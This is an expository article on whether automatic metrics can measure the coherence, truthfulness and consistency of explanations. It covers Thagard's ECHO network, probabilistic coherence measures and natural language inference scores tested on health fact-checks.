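# Coherence, truthfulness and consistency in explanations, and how far they can be measured automatically

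## What people look for in an explanation, and how a score can be tested

An explanation answers why something happened or why something is so. Philosophers have argued for millennia about what makes an explanation good, and psychologists have run experiments on the question for half a century. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, when they built expert systems that had to justify their advice, and returned to it in the 2010s. By then, many automated decisions came from machine learning programs, which extract their rules from data, and even the engineers who built these programs often could not tell why they produced a given output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such outputs.

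To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers can ask people to judge them, which takes time and money. They can also use an automatic metric, a score that a program computes from the explanation and, where needed, from the system behind it, with no person judging that explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Many scores are named after qualities that people value in an explanation, including coherence, truthfulness and consistency. Whether a score measures the quality it is named after depends first on what people mean by these words.

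### What people prefer

Miller (2018) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuition of a good explanation, and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Four criteria by which people judge an explanation stand out in that literature: its probability, its simplicity (it cites few causes), its generality (it accounts for many events) and its coherence with what they already believe. The philosopher Paul Thagard had built a formal theory around the last three.

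An experiment by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall illustrates the preference for simple and general explanations. Participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and suffered from nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo noted that three misfortunes at once are also less likely than one pregnancy, so the participants might have been judging by probability. She ran a similar experiment and told some participants how common each disease was, with figures that made the combination of separate causes more likely than the single cause. The preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear. Participants chose the combination only when it was a good deal more likely, and the preference weakened further when Lombrozo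 told them the joint probability.

People judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by the probability of the cited cause, according to *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). Miller's example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Oxygen in the atmosphere was a known cause and a faulty seal only a likely one, but the seal is the better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. On this account, truth is necessary but not sufficient. However, Miller counts a claim as true if it is true or if the reader considers it likely, which blurs truth with belief.

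People also tend to ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and they expect one or two well-chosen causes in reply, seldom the whole causal history. In this respect explaining resembles other conversation, for which the philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that cooperative speakers follow:

- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack sufficient evidence for.
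- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Miller cites an experiment in which participants studied a police report about someone charged with assault after a school fight, then explained the assault to a partner. They picked causes they thought the partner did not know, so they explained the same event differently to different people. A program that scores a text without information about its reader cannot detect whether the text makes this adjustment.

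### Eight meanings in one refused loan

Suppose Mara applies for a loan, a bank's model rejects her application, and a clerk sends her this letter: "We refused the loan because your income is too low for it. You earn 2,000 euros a month, and the repayments would come to 1,100."

The letter is internally coherent because its second sentence supports the first. If the second sentence had been "You have lived at your address for six years", the letter would not contradict itself, but its two sentences would be unrelated. The letter is also coherent with Mara's prior beliefs, because Mara expects banks to look at income. A letter that gave the day of the week on which Mara applied as the reason would not fit those beliefs, even if a badly built model really did depend on the day.

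Truthfulness has three senses. The letter is factually true if Mara does earn 2,000 euros and the repayments would come to 1,100. It is faithful if her income led the model to refuse. If the model relied on her postcode instead, the explanation is false even though every figure is correct, because it misdescribes how the system reached its output. The third sense, sincerity, depends on whether the clerk believes what the letter says. A clerk who believes an unfaithful letter obeys Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false, but breaks his rule against speaking without sufficient evidence.

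Consistency also has three senses. The most common is logical consistency, meaning that an explanation does not contradict itself. Mara's letter would contradict itself if it went on to call her income ample for the loan. Some studies use a stricter sense, in which the conclusion must follow from what the explanation states. Mara's letter fails this test because it doesn't connect repayments of 1,100 euros with a refusal. If it added "We refuse whenever repayments exceed half of income", the refusal would follow. The third sense is stability across explanations. A neighbour with nearly the same finances should receive nearly the same reason, and a second run on Mara's own application should not produce a new one.

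Researchers have no common vocabulary for these senses. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve properties of a good explanation. In their list, "coherence" means fit with background knowledge and beliefs, and "consistency" means that identical inputs receive identical explanations. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, uses "internal consistency" for freedom from contradiction and "universal consistency" for fit with accepted beliefs, which Nauta and colleagues call "coherence". Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys and found that metrics with the same name were also defined differently.

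### Faithful or merely convincing

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote that many researchers failed to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which they considered dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

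Their argument implies that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. People's ratings therefore measure plausibility. Researchers also cannot infer faithfulness from users performing better with explanations than without. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not show which words the model relied on.

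Dembinsky and colleagues describe a heat map, which marks the regions of an image on which a model supposedly based its output. If the map for a photograph of a bird looks wrong, a viewer cannot tell whether the model is flawed or the method that drew the map failed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate dimensions of quality and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people reach their goals.

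### Testing with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that much XAI evaluation still relied on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed dividing evaluation into three kinds, and most later surveys have adopted this division.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real task. For example, a researcher might check whether doctors make fewer diagnostic errors with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the system's output from the input and the explanation. The second task measures simulatability, which is how well someone with an explanation can predict what the system will do. Functionally-grounded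 evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or property in question. They also allowed it for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers have not kept to these conditions. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, each of which introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences. A third offered nothing beyond hand-picked examples, and 58% applied some quantitative test. Only 22% tested the method on users, a share that hardly changed over the period. Of those user studies, 23% involved domain experts, or about sixteen of the 312 papers.

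A newer count by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found user studies in 11% of 617 papers on explainability and tests of faithfulness in 56%. The papers came from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). At the leading 2025 conferences on computer vision and on language processing, the share with user studies was 19 to 20%. The drop from 22% to 11% does not prove a decline, because the two teams covered different conferences and selected papers differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model record what each paper claimed, so their figures count user studies regardless of quality.

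*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found human tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. It looked for such tests only in papers whose title or abstract contained phrases like "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The search terms left out "user study", probably the most common phrase, so 0.7% is best read as a minimum.

### Techniques behind the scores

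Four techniques recur in this research, two of them for checking explanations and two for producing them.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "Mara earns 2,000 euros a month" entails "Mara has an income", contradicts "Mara earns nothing" and is neutral towards "Mara owns a car". Trained models do this automatically and return a probability for each of the three answers, so they are an obvious tool for finding contradictions. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. An LLM judge is one that a researcher prompts to rate or compare texts in place of a person.

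Feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for a model's output. Sun describes two common approaches. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near a single case. SHAP uses Shapley values, from game theory, which average what a feature contributes across all combinations of the other features. Suppose the bank's model puts an average applicant's chance of approval at 60% and Mara's at 10%. Using only Mara's income, the estimate would be 30%, and using only her length of employment, it would be 50%. Income then lowers the chance by 30 points when it is added first (60 to 30) and by 40 when it is added second (50 to 10), for an average of 35. The same calculation gives employment 15, and the two shares add up to the gap of 50 points.

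A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "Had you earned 2,200 euros a month, we would have approved the loan." It suits people's habit of asking why one thing happened rather than another.

### Testing the score itself

A score needs to be reliable, which means that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Reliability is not enough, because a word count is perfectly reliable but does not measure truth. Human raters and LLM judges may or may not be reliable in a given study, so researchers usually check by having two raters judge the same items.

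Raw agreement can mislead because some of it comes about by chance. To check their language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 of its yes-or-no questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88%). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance with the formula κ = (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters answer yes half the time, c is 0.5 and 88% agreement gives a kappa of 0.76. If both answer yes only 11% of the time, as with the question about user studies, they would agree on 80% of items by chance, and 88% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.39. The same percentage agreement can therefore give very different kappas. Neither value is the true one for the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, because the 25 checks came from twenty different questions.

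To compare a metric with people, researchers compute a correlation, which runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Take five explanations with invented scores:

| Explanation | Metric score | Mean reader rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 |
| E | 1.0 | 5 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of values lie to a straight line. Here it is 0.85, lowered partly by the outlying score of E. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, not the distances between them. Spearman's version is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Only A and B have swapped places, so S is 2 and the result is 0.90. Kendall's version compares the order of each pair of items. Nine of the ten possible pairs are in the same order on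 both lists and one is reversed, so the result is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.80. In a small sample, a metric can get a high correlation by chance. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those would give a Spearman correlation of 0.90 or more. Unreliable raters lower the correlation, because no metric can correlate well with ratings that are mostly noise.

A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after. A high correlation with ratings is evidence of validity only if the ratings capture that property. Satisfaction ratings are a poor choice. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a program that taught people chess concepts to show that most explanations raise users' satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Ratings of how convincing an explanation is can validate a metric of plausibility but, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument,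 not a metric of faithfulness, however strong the correlation.

Faithfulness metrics can also give misleading scores. Gipiškis and Kurasova examine a popular one that deletes the supposedly most important parts of an input, one after another, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A steep fall is supposed to show that the explanation identified what the model relied on, but confidence may also collapse simply because an image with holes in it looks unlike the training images. One remedy in Nauta and colleagues' catalogue is to start with a model whose rules a person can read, so that researchers know the right explanation before they score any.

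## Coherence as a formula

Researchers have tried two ways to define how well an explanation "hangs together" so that a program can calculate it. One represents an explanation as a network of statements that support or compete with each other, and the other uses probability theory. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) presents the best-known network model, a program called ECHO that implements the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of when people should accept a hypothesis. He applied ECHO to Lavoisier's case for oxygen, Darwin's case for evolution and several criminal trials.

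### Seven principles

The theory concerns propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. Two propositions cohere if they hold together, and "incohere" if they resist holding together. Thagard revised his principles over the years, and the version in Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. The same goes for incoherence.
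2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are.
3. Analogy: if similar hypotheses explain similar facts, the two hypotheses cohere and so do the two facts.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
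6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the others. If many relevant findings remain unexplained, a hypothesis that explains only a few of them becomes less acceptable.

*Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence* (Mills and Gutierrez, 2016) summarises the 1989 list, which had no principle of competition. The list ended instead with the principle that the coherence of the whole system depends on the relations between its parts. Thagard added competition because scientists treat some hypotheses as rivals even when both could be true. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but researchers usually argue for one against the other.

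In this theory, "explains" is a stricter relation than "implies". If general relativity implies that the planets move as they do, general relativity plus today's baseball scores implies it too. If implication were enough for coherence, the baseball scores would cohere with the motion of the planets.

The principles cover both internal coherence and coherence with prior beliefs. A user can enter only the statements in an explanation to measure how well they support one another, or add the reader's prior beliefs to measure how well the explanation fits those beliefs.

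### Running ECHO by hand

ECHO's user types in statements such as "H1 and H2 together explain E1" and marks which propositions are data. The program creates a node for each proposition, then puts a positive link between propositions that cohere and a negative link between those that incohere. It also links each piece of data to an evidence node, whose activation stays at 1. Every other node's activation starts at 0 and can move between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance).

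In each cycle, the program first computes a node's net input by multiplying the activation of each neighbour by the weight of the link and adding up the results. It then updates the node's activation, a, as follows:

- If the net input is positive: new a = a × (1 − d) + net × (1 − a)
- Otherwise: new a = a × (1 − d) + net × (a + 1)

Here d is a decay rate that pulls every activation back towards 0. Thagard set it to 0.05, with 0.04 for positive links and −0.06 for negative ones. He chose these values after varying all three between 0.01 and 0.1 in 1,000 runs for most of his major examples. The networks settled well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones.

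Consider again Mara, whose loan application a bank's model rejected. Let E1 be the fact that the model refused Mara, and E2 the fact that it refused another applicant with a low income but a different postcode. H1 is the hypothesis that the model penalises low incomes, and it explains both facts. H2 is the hypothesis that the model penalises Mara's postcode, and it explains only E1. Since both hypotheses explain E1, ECHO puts a negative link between them. Using 0.04 for all positive links, including those from the evidence node, gives these activations:

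| Cycle | E1 | E2 | H1 (income) | H2 (postcode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0764 | 0.0764 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.1097 | 0.1096 | 0.0090 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.1403 | 0.1401 | 0.0170 | 0.0080 |
| Settled | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | −0.17 |

In the first cycle, only the two facts receive input, because only they have a link to the evidence node. In the second, H1 receives 0.04 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.0032 and H2 receives half as much. In the third, the negative link reduces H2's net input to 0.04 × 0.0764 − 0.06 × 0.0032 = 0.0029, so its activation becomes 0.0016 × 0.95 + 0.0029 × 0.9984 = 0.0044. H2's activation keeps rising for a while, but its net input turns negative once H1's activation exceeds two-thirds of E1's. H2 settles at −0.17, which counts as a rejection.

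But no observation contradicts the postcode hypothesis. ECHO rejects it only because a competing hypothesis explains more. That may be reasonable for a murder with one culprit, but a bank's model could easily use both income and postcode. The user can prevent the rejection by stating that the two hypotheses explain E1 together, which makes ECHO replace the negative link between them with a positive one. But the user would already need to know that the model uses both.

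### Comparing ECHO with people

The psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested Thagard's theory in 1993. They derived four predictions from it. People should prefer explanations that account for more of the evidence, that need fewer assumptions and that are themselves explained by other causes. They should also find an explanation weaker when good alternatives are available. Participants read short stories containing several events, such as the one about Cheryl, and rated possible explanations. Van Overwalle reports in *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction* that the results supported all four predictions and that ECHO closely reproduced the participants' ratings.

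The evidence for simplicity was the weakest, because probability could also explain why participants preferred pregnancy. They preferred it whether they were asked how probable or how good the explanation was. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also collected ratings of how probable each cause was on its own. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, noted that the product of the three causes' probabilities is lower than the probability of the single cause in every story.

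An earlier experiment by the psychologist David Lagnado separated simplicity from probability by telling participants how likely each explanation was. They relied on the probabilities and showed no preference for simpler explanations. However, the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the same problem with several sets of probabilities, which made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess.

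Lombrozo used invented diseases on an alien planet so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. In her first experiment, with 48 students, some had to explain two symptoms without knowing how common any disease was. They could choose one disease that caused both symptoms or two diseases that caused one each, and 96% chose the single disease. Of these, 39% justified their choice by saying that one disease was more likely, another 39% by saying that it was sufficient, and 17% by appealing to simplicity. Other participants chose between two single diseases, one affecting 73 of 750 aliens and the other 50, and 92% chose the more common one. Many participants seem to have treated simplicity as a clue to probability. However, as the previous section described, participants in her later experiments still preferred a single cause, though less strongly, when they knew how common the diseases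 were.

*From Probability to Consilience* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to interpret results with alien diseases. The rule can be written as log P(H | E) = log P(E | H) + log P(H) − log P(E), where P(H | E) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. The first term on the right reflects how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence. Simplicity belongs in the second, which is fixed before any evidence arrives. People's choices fit this pattern, with a constant penalty for elaborate explanations. Such a penalty matters less as evidence accumulates. ECHO's penalty grows with each new fact, because ECHO weakens every link between a group of hypotheses and the facts they jointly explain.

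ECHO's match with the ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a quite different program often came closer to Read and Marcus-Newhall's data, although neither fit perfectly. That program, a network built by Van Overwalle, learns the strength of each cause from examples by correcting its prediction errors. Van Overwalle also pointed out that ECHO ignores how often a cause and its effect occur together, which is central to judging causes. In one of Thagard's own examples, the murder trial of Craig Peyer, ECHO readily rejected the hypothesis that Peyer was innocent, but the jury failed to reach a unanimous verdict.

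### Coherence as probability

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a much shorter formula in 1999. The coherence of two statements, A and B, is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

If the two statements are independent, the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratio is 1. The statements cohere if the ratio is above 1 and conflict if it is below 1. Contradictory statements score 0, since they cannot both be true.

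David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed a rival formula, P(A and B) / P(A or B). It measures overlap by taking the cases in which at least one statement is true and giving the share in which both are. An example from the philosopher Wouter Meijs shows how far the two formulas can diverge. Each suspect in a group is equally likely to be the murderer, and the two statements are "The murderer is Japanese" and "The murderer owns a samurai sword".

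| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Japanese suspects | 1,059 | 10 |
| Suspects with a samurai sword | 1,059 | 10 |
| Suspects who are both | 9 | 9 |
| Shogenji's ratio | 80.3 | 9 |
| Overlap | 0.004 | 0.818 |

In the large group, nine suspects fit both descriptions, which is 80 times the roughly 0.11 expected by chance, so Shogenji's ratio is high. But the overlap is tiny, because more than 99% of the Japanese suspects in that group own no samurai sword. In the small group, nine of the ten Japanese suspects own one. Shogenji's ratio measures how much more often two statements are true together than expected by chance, while overlap measures how close they come to being true in the same cases. Both are reasonable interpretations of "hanging together".

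With three or more statements, Shogenji's ratio can also fail to reflect how well pairs of them agree. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a robbery, and each witness narrows the culprit to three suspects. In one group, the three witnesses name suspects 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; and 1, 3 and 4. In a second group, they name 1, 2 and 3; 1, 4 and 5; and 1, 6 and 7. Only suspect 1 fits all the testimony in either group, so the ratio is 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.7, for both. Yet any two witnesses in the first group agree on two suspects, while any two in the second agree on only one. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who devised this case, proposed averaging the logarithm of the ratio over all subsets of the statements, which gives the first group a higher score.

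Other philosophers measure coherence by mutual support. They split the statements into two groups in every possible way, including splits that leave some statements out, and average how strongly one group supports the other. The result depends on the definition of support. William Roche uses plain conditional probability, so for two statements his measure is the average of P(A | B) and P(B | A). In the samurai case, this gives 0.0085 for the large group and 0.9 for the small one.

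### Which measure matches people's judgements

In *Probabilistic coherence measures*, Koscholke and Jekel (2017) compared 18 such measures with the judgements of 57 participants in Göttingen. The participants worked through ten cases from the philosophical literature, including the samurai and the robbery. For most of these, they said which of two sets of statements fitted together better, or that both did so equally well. They then rated each set on a slider from −100 to 100.

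The measures predicted between 31% and 60% of individual choices. Guessing among the three possible answers would predict a third. Overlap, a version of overlap that averages over subsets, and Roche's measure did best, at about 60% each. Roche's measure also predicted the slider ratings best, by a wide margin, with a correlation of 0.84 between its predictions and the participants' average ratings of 20 sets of statements. Averaging hides disagreement between participants, so this correlation does not show that the measure can predict how an individual will respond.

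In one case, participants ranked five pairs of witnesses to a murder in Tokyo. The city is divided into 100 equal squares, and the body is equally likely to be in any of them. In one pair, the witnesses place the body in squares 41 to 60 and 51 to 70. In another, they place it in squares 39 to 61 and 50 to 72. Shogenji's ratio is higher for the first pair (0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5, against 0.12 / 0.0529 = 2.27). Overlap is higher for the second (12 shared squares out of 34, or 0.35, against 10 out of 30, or 0.33). Of the 57 participants, 25 agreed with overlap on the order of these two pairs and on the top three places. Fewer gave the opposite order. Koscholke and Jekel report 14%, although their overall total implies 24%. About a third gave a ranking that matched none of the measures.

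These results concern puzzles in which participants could count suspects or squares. The measures are much harder to test on anything resembling a full explanation. *Why Coherence Matters*, a paper on coherence in reasoning, notes that its test cases usually involve only two or three pieces of information, because people lack reliable intuitions about larger sets.

### Explanatory power

Coherence is symmetric, but explanation is not: a virus explains a fever, and the fever does not explain the virus. Some philosophers have therefore proposed formulas for explanatory power, meaning how far a hypothesis would make a fact less surprising. Schupbach and Jan Sprenger defined it as

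(P(H | E) − P(H | not E)) / (P(H | E) + P(H | not E)).

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between two urns and draws a ball from the chosen urn. The first urn holds 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and the second holds 15 black and 25 white. If the ball is black, the probability that it came from the first urn is 2/3, and if it is white, 2/7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the power of "It came from the first urn" to explain a black ball is (2/3 − 2/7) / (2/3 + 2/7), or 0.4.

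A simpler alternative divides P(E | H) by P(E), which gives 0.75 / 0.5625, or 1.33. When a hypothesis guarantees a fact, Schupbach and Sprenger's formula always gives its maximum of 1, whereas the simpler ratio is higher for facts that were less expected.

In 2011, Schupbach tested several formulas with an urn task of this kind. Participants saw a series of draws and repeatedly judged how well a hypothesis about the urn explained the results. Schupbach and Sprenger's formula came closest to their judgements. Here too, the task supplied every probability.

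### Who supplies the links and the probabilities

Neither approach can start from the text of an explanation alone. ECHO's user must say what explains what, and small choices can change the result. If Mara's clerk forgets to enter that the income hypothesis explains the second refusal, the network loses its clear preference between the two hypotheses, which become interchangeable and both settle at about 0.17. Thagard's tests do not address this problem, because they varied the link weights but not the user's statements.

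Probabilistic measures need even more input. A full probability distribution over ten statements, each true or false, takes 1,023 probabilities. A measure of mutual support such as Roche's then averages 57,002 comparisons between groups of statements. A computer can do the averaging easily, but nobody knows the probabilities for an ordinary paragraph.

Thagard replies that this comparison favours ECHO. He showed how to translate an ECHO network into a probabilistic one, and found that the translation required many conditional probabilities that nobody was likely to have. ECHO instead uses statements such as "H1 explains E1", which are much easier to provide. He therefore regards ECHO as an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning. This is a good reason to prefer ECHO to a full probabilistic model, but a person still has to read the explanation and judge what explains what, so the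 score is not yet an automatic metric.

Later researchers have used natural language inference models to extract links from text, so that a person does not have to. These models detect contradiction, which corresponds to Thagard's fifth principle, but they also detect entailment, which he considered too weak to count as explanation.

### Coherence and truth

A more fundamental objection is that a coherent set of statements need not be likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a result of this kind in 2003, and Olsson proved another. They asked whether, when witnesses report independently of each other, more coherent reports are always more likely to be true, other things being equal.

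Bovens and Hartmann assume that each witness reports on a different statement, and that the report depends only on whether that statement is true. All witnesses are equally reliable. They may be wrong, but they are more likely to report a statement if it is true than if it is false. The measure of coherence must depend only on the probabilities of the statements, not on the witnesses. "Other things being equal" means that the witnesses' reliability and the initial probability that all the statements are true stay the same.

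A numerical example shows why no measure can succeed under these assumptions. Take two sets of three statements, with these invented probabilities before anyone testifies:

| Number of false statements | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Let x be the probability that a witness reports a false statement, divided by the probability that the witness reports a true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that all three statements are true, once three witnesses have reported them, is

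- 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3x + 0.6x³) for set S
- 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1x + 0.8x²) for set T

With good witnesses (x = 0.1), this comes to 0.77 for S and 0.85 for T. With poor ones (x = 0.6), it is 0.24 for S and 0.22 for T, so the order reverses. A coherence measure doesn't depend on how reliable the witnesses are, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases. If it ranks one set above the other, that ranking will be wrong in one of the cases.

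Olsson's result needs only two witnesses, who make the same claim. Each is either perfectly reliable or guessing, and nobody knows which. A guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's initial probability. Olsson fixes the chance that a witness is reliable and varies the claim's initial probability. If each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, their agreement raises a claim with an initial probability of 0.1 to 0.58, and one with an initial probability of 0.5 to 0.69. If each has an 80% chance, the first claim rises to 0.995 and the second to 0.988. Again, which claim ends up more probable depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable, which the measure leaves out.

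Defenders of coherence, including Meijs and Igor Douven, have replied that the results depend on what one holds fixed. Under Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, for example, if there are only two statements and the initial probability that both are true stays the same, greater overlap always makes them more likely to be true after the witnesses have reported. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but coherence can still be a useful sign of truth in narrower circumstances.

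Thagard has a different defence, because his theory does not rely on coherence alone. Observations get support of their own, so a hypothesis has to connect with the evidence to gain acceptance. However, ECHO gives this support to any statement the user labels as data, so an invented observation gets as much support as a real one.

The assumption of independent witnesses matters most for explanations. When people who have not spoken to each other tell matching stories, the match is some evidence that the stories are true. But the sentences of Mara's letter all come from one clerk or program, which can make up an income and then choose a repayment figure to fit it, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence of truth.

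## Coherence checked sentence by sentence in health fact-checks

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) was an early attempt to compute coherence from the text alone, using natural language inference models. Its dataset, PUBHEALTH, contains 11,832 health claims from fact-checking sites, two news agencies and a site that reviews health news. Each claim has a verdict (true, false, mixture or unproven) and a journalist's text that serves as the explanation. About a third of the claims are news agency headlines, and their "explanation" is the story's opening paragraph, which usually repeats the headline in more detail.

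Kotonya and Toni also trained two programs to write explanations by summarising the article about a claim. They trained one on PUBHEALTH and the other on fact-checks and news about other subjects. The usual score for summaries counts the words they share with a reference text. Kotonya and Toni thought this was an incomplete measure of an explanation's quality, so they defined three further properties that people could judge and a program could compute.

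### Three definitions

Let C be a claim and e₁ to eₙ the sentences of its explanation. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

- Strong global coherence: every sentence entails the claim (eᵢ ⊨ C for every i).
- Weak global coherence: no sentence contradicts the claim (eᵢ ⊭ ¬C for every i).
- Local coherence: no two sentences contradict each other (eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ for every i and j).

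The word "coherence" came from Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods. There it means an explanation's fit with the reader's prior knowledge, whereas the three definitions above do not mention a reader. Sokol and Flach considered this fit highly subjective and impossible for a system to achieve without a model of its reader.

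Local coherence is logical consistency in the sense of freedom from contradiction. It is a weaker demand than internal coherence, because unrelated sentences can satisfy it. (IBE-Eval, a method for choosing between rival explanations, uses "coherence" for the strength of entailment within an explanation's steps.)

### False claims

A good explanation of why a claim is false will often contradict the claim, which would violate weak global coherence. Kotonya and Toni therefore treat a contradiction between the explanation and the claim as neutral when the verdict is "false". An explanation that entails the false claim is still counted as entailing it.

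Because of this exception, an explanation of a false claim always satisfies weak global coherence, which only a contradiction could violate. An explanation that correctly contradicts a false claim can never satisfy strong global coherence, because the contradiction counts as "neutral" and the strong property requires entailment. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the test set in which 387 of the 1,232 claims are false. So 31% of explanations satisfy the weak property whatever they contain, and at most 69% could satisfy the strong one if all explanations were correct.

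One of those false claims is that the Obama administration shut down Amber Alert, which broadcasts alerts about abducted children, because of a government shutdown. Zarharan and colleagues gave several language models the claim, its verdict and a summary of the evidence, and asked for an explanation. One model repeated the claim word for word. Since a sentence entails itself, this output satisfies all three properties. Another model wrote that the program "was not shut down during the government shutdown", which is correct but fails the strong property.

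Weak global coherence makes no exception for claims with the verdict "mixture". One such claim in PUBHEALTH is that expired pancake mix is dangerously toxic. The journalist explains that mouldy mix can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, but mix past its date is not inherently dangerous to healthy people. The second part contradicts the claim, so the explanation violates weak global coherence even though it is a good one.

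### Comparing the programs with people

Five annotators judged 25 randomly chosen entries, each with the journalist's explanation and one from each program. Three inference models then scored the explanations for the whole test set. Two were trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs built from photo captions, and the third on MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. The table gives the percentage of explanations that satisfied each property.

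| Property | Explanations by | People | Decomposable attention (SNLI) | RoBERTa (SNLI) | RoBERTa (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global | Journalists | 76.8 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| | General program | 53.6 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | Health program | 60.4 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Weak global | Journalists | 98.4 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 87.5 |
| | General program | 88.8 | 89.5 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| | Health program | 76.8 | 89.7 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
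| Local | Journalists | 65.6 | 55.2 | 52.1 | 54.8 |
| | General program | 58.1 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| | Health program | 59.3 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 62.4 |

Kotonya and Toni concluded that inference models approximate people's judgements reliably for local coherence and weak global coherence, but poorly for strong global coherence. They said a larger human study would be needed to verify this.

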